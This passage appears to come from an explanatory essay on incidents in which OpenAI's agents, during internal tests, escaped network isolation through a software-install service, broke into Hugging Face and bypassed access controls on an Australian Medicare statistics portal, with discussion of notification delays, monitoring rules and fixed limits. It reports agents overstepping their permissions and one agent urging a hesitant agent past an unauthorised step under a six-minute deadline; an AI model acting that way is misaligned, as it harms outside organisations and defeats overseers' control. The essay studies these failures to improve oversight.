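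Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. OpenAI accepts that some should have triggered a faster response. There is little independent evidence on this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the sightings in May and the alert on 19 July that started OpenAI's own investigation.

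OpenAI afterwards required monitoring whenever models at or above a certain level of capability use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It also clarified who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The team that saw the agents in May had no such rule for handling a worrying but unexplained observation.

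The Australian breach went unnoticed for longer. An agent researching medical spending for an internal test bypassed access controls on a site that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that ministers considered the impact relatively minor. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

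OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search the records of billions of earlier runs. It then waited about four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. That is nearly twice the 15 days Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows for most serious incidents, though the article would not have covered this internal test. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

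OpenAI sent the notice as an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address where the public reports such problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first read it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, reported it to the national cybersecurity agency the same day. The prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after the email. In the meantime, the agency's staff treated the message like any other tip-off, which was reasonable given how it reached them.

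Services Australia couldn't correct the problem earlier because it had not detected the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Services Australia didn't know about the weakness for 83 days, and during that time anyone else who found it could have used it.

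Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to notify people even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. An early notice may be wrong and waste the recipient's time, but here the recipient was better able than OpenAI to check the facts. The Australian government set up a taskforce, asked for the portal's data to move to a better protected site, and considered requiring companies to report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome that requirement.

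By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. The records already existed, but there were too many for people to read, and nobody had set up an automated system to read them as they came in.

### When correction comes too late

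All these repairs depended on having time to make them. The agents had spread widely through Hugging Face's systems by 12 July, a week before OpenAI's security alert. When one agent hesitated because it thought the next step was unauthorised, another messaged it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is real could act too late, even if the alarm works perfectly.

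Noticing trouble quickly isn't always enough, because some harm can't be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's public post, but other people had already read it and used its method in their own entries, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. This did no obvious damage, since the post described a way to train a small language model faster. If it had contained patients' records, closing it would have limited further copying, but people who had read the records would still have known what was in them.

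The best argument for fixed limits set in advance is that some harm can't be reversed. Suppose a monitor catches 99 out of 100 harmful actions in time to reverse them. The one it misses might delete a file that has a backup, which someone could restore in an afternoon. But if it releases the design of a dangerous pathogen, catching the other 99 doesn't undo the harm. An organisation has to prevent the first failure of that kind and can't rely on learning from it.

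Fixed limits, such as connectors shaped to fit only the right wires, also guard against mistakes nobody has foreseen. But they can fail, as one did at the start of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had cut its test environments off from the internet, except for a service that models needed to install software. The company had tested this setup, but the agents got out through that service. Adding limits and making them stricter causes other problems. When Penda set its threshold for red alerts too low, it found that clinicians might begin to ignore them. Staff who can't do their jobs within a limit will also usually ask for an exception.

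Strict rules suit actions that are irreversible, as the shootdown over Iraq suggested, or too fast for anyone to correct. People can often identify these actions before the system is used by asking whether there is a backup, whether information would leave the organisation and whether someone could be hurt. They will sometimes get it wrong, because the answer depends on what the system finds. The Medicare agent's break-in, for example, was minor largely because the portal held only statistics.

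A limit that only delays harm is also useful if someone is watching. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If OpenAI is right that its monitors would have given more than a day's warning, a barrier that delayed the agents for those three days would have been enough, as long as someone received the alert and had the authority to stop the tests.
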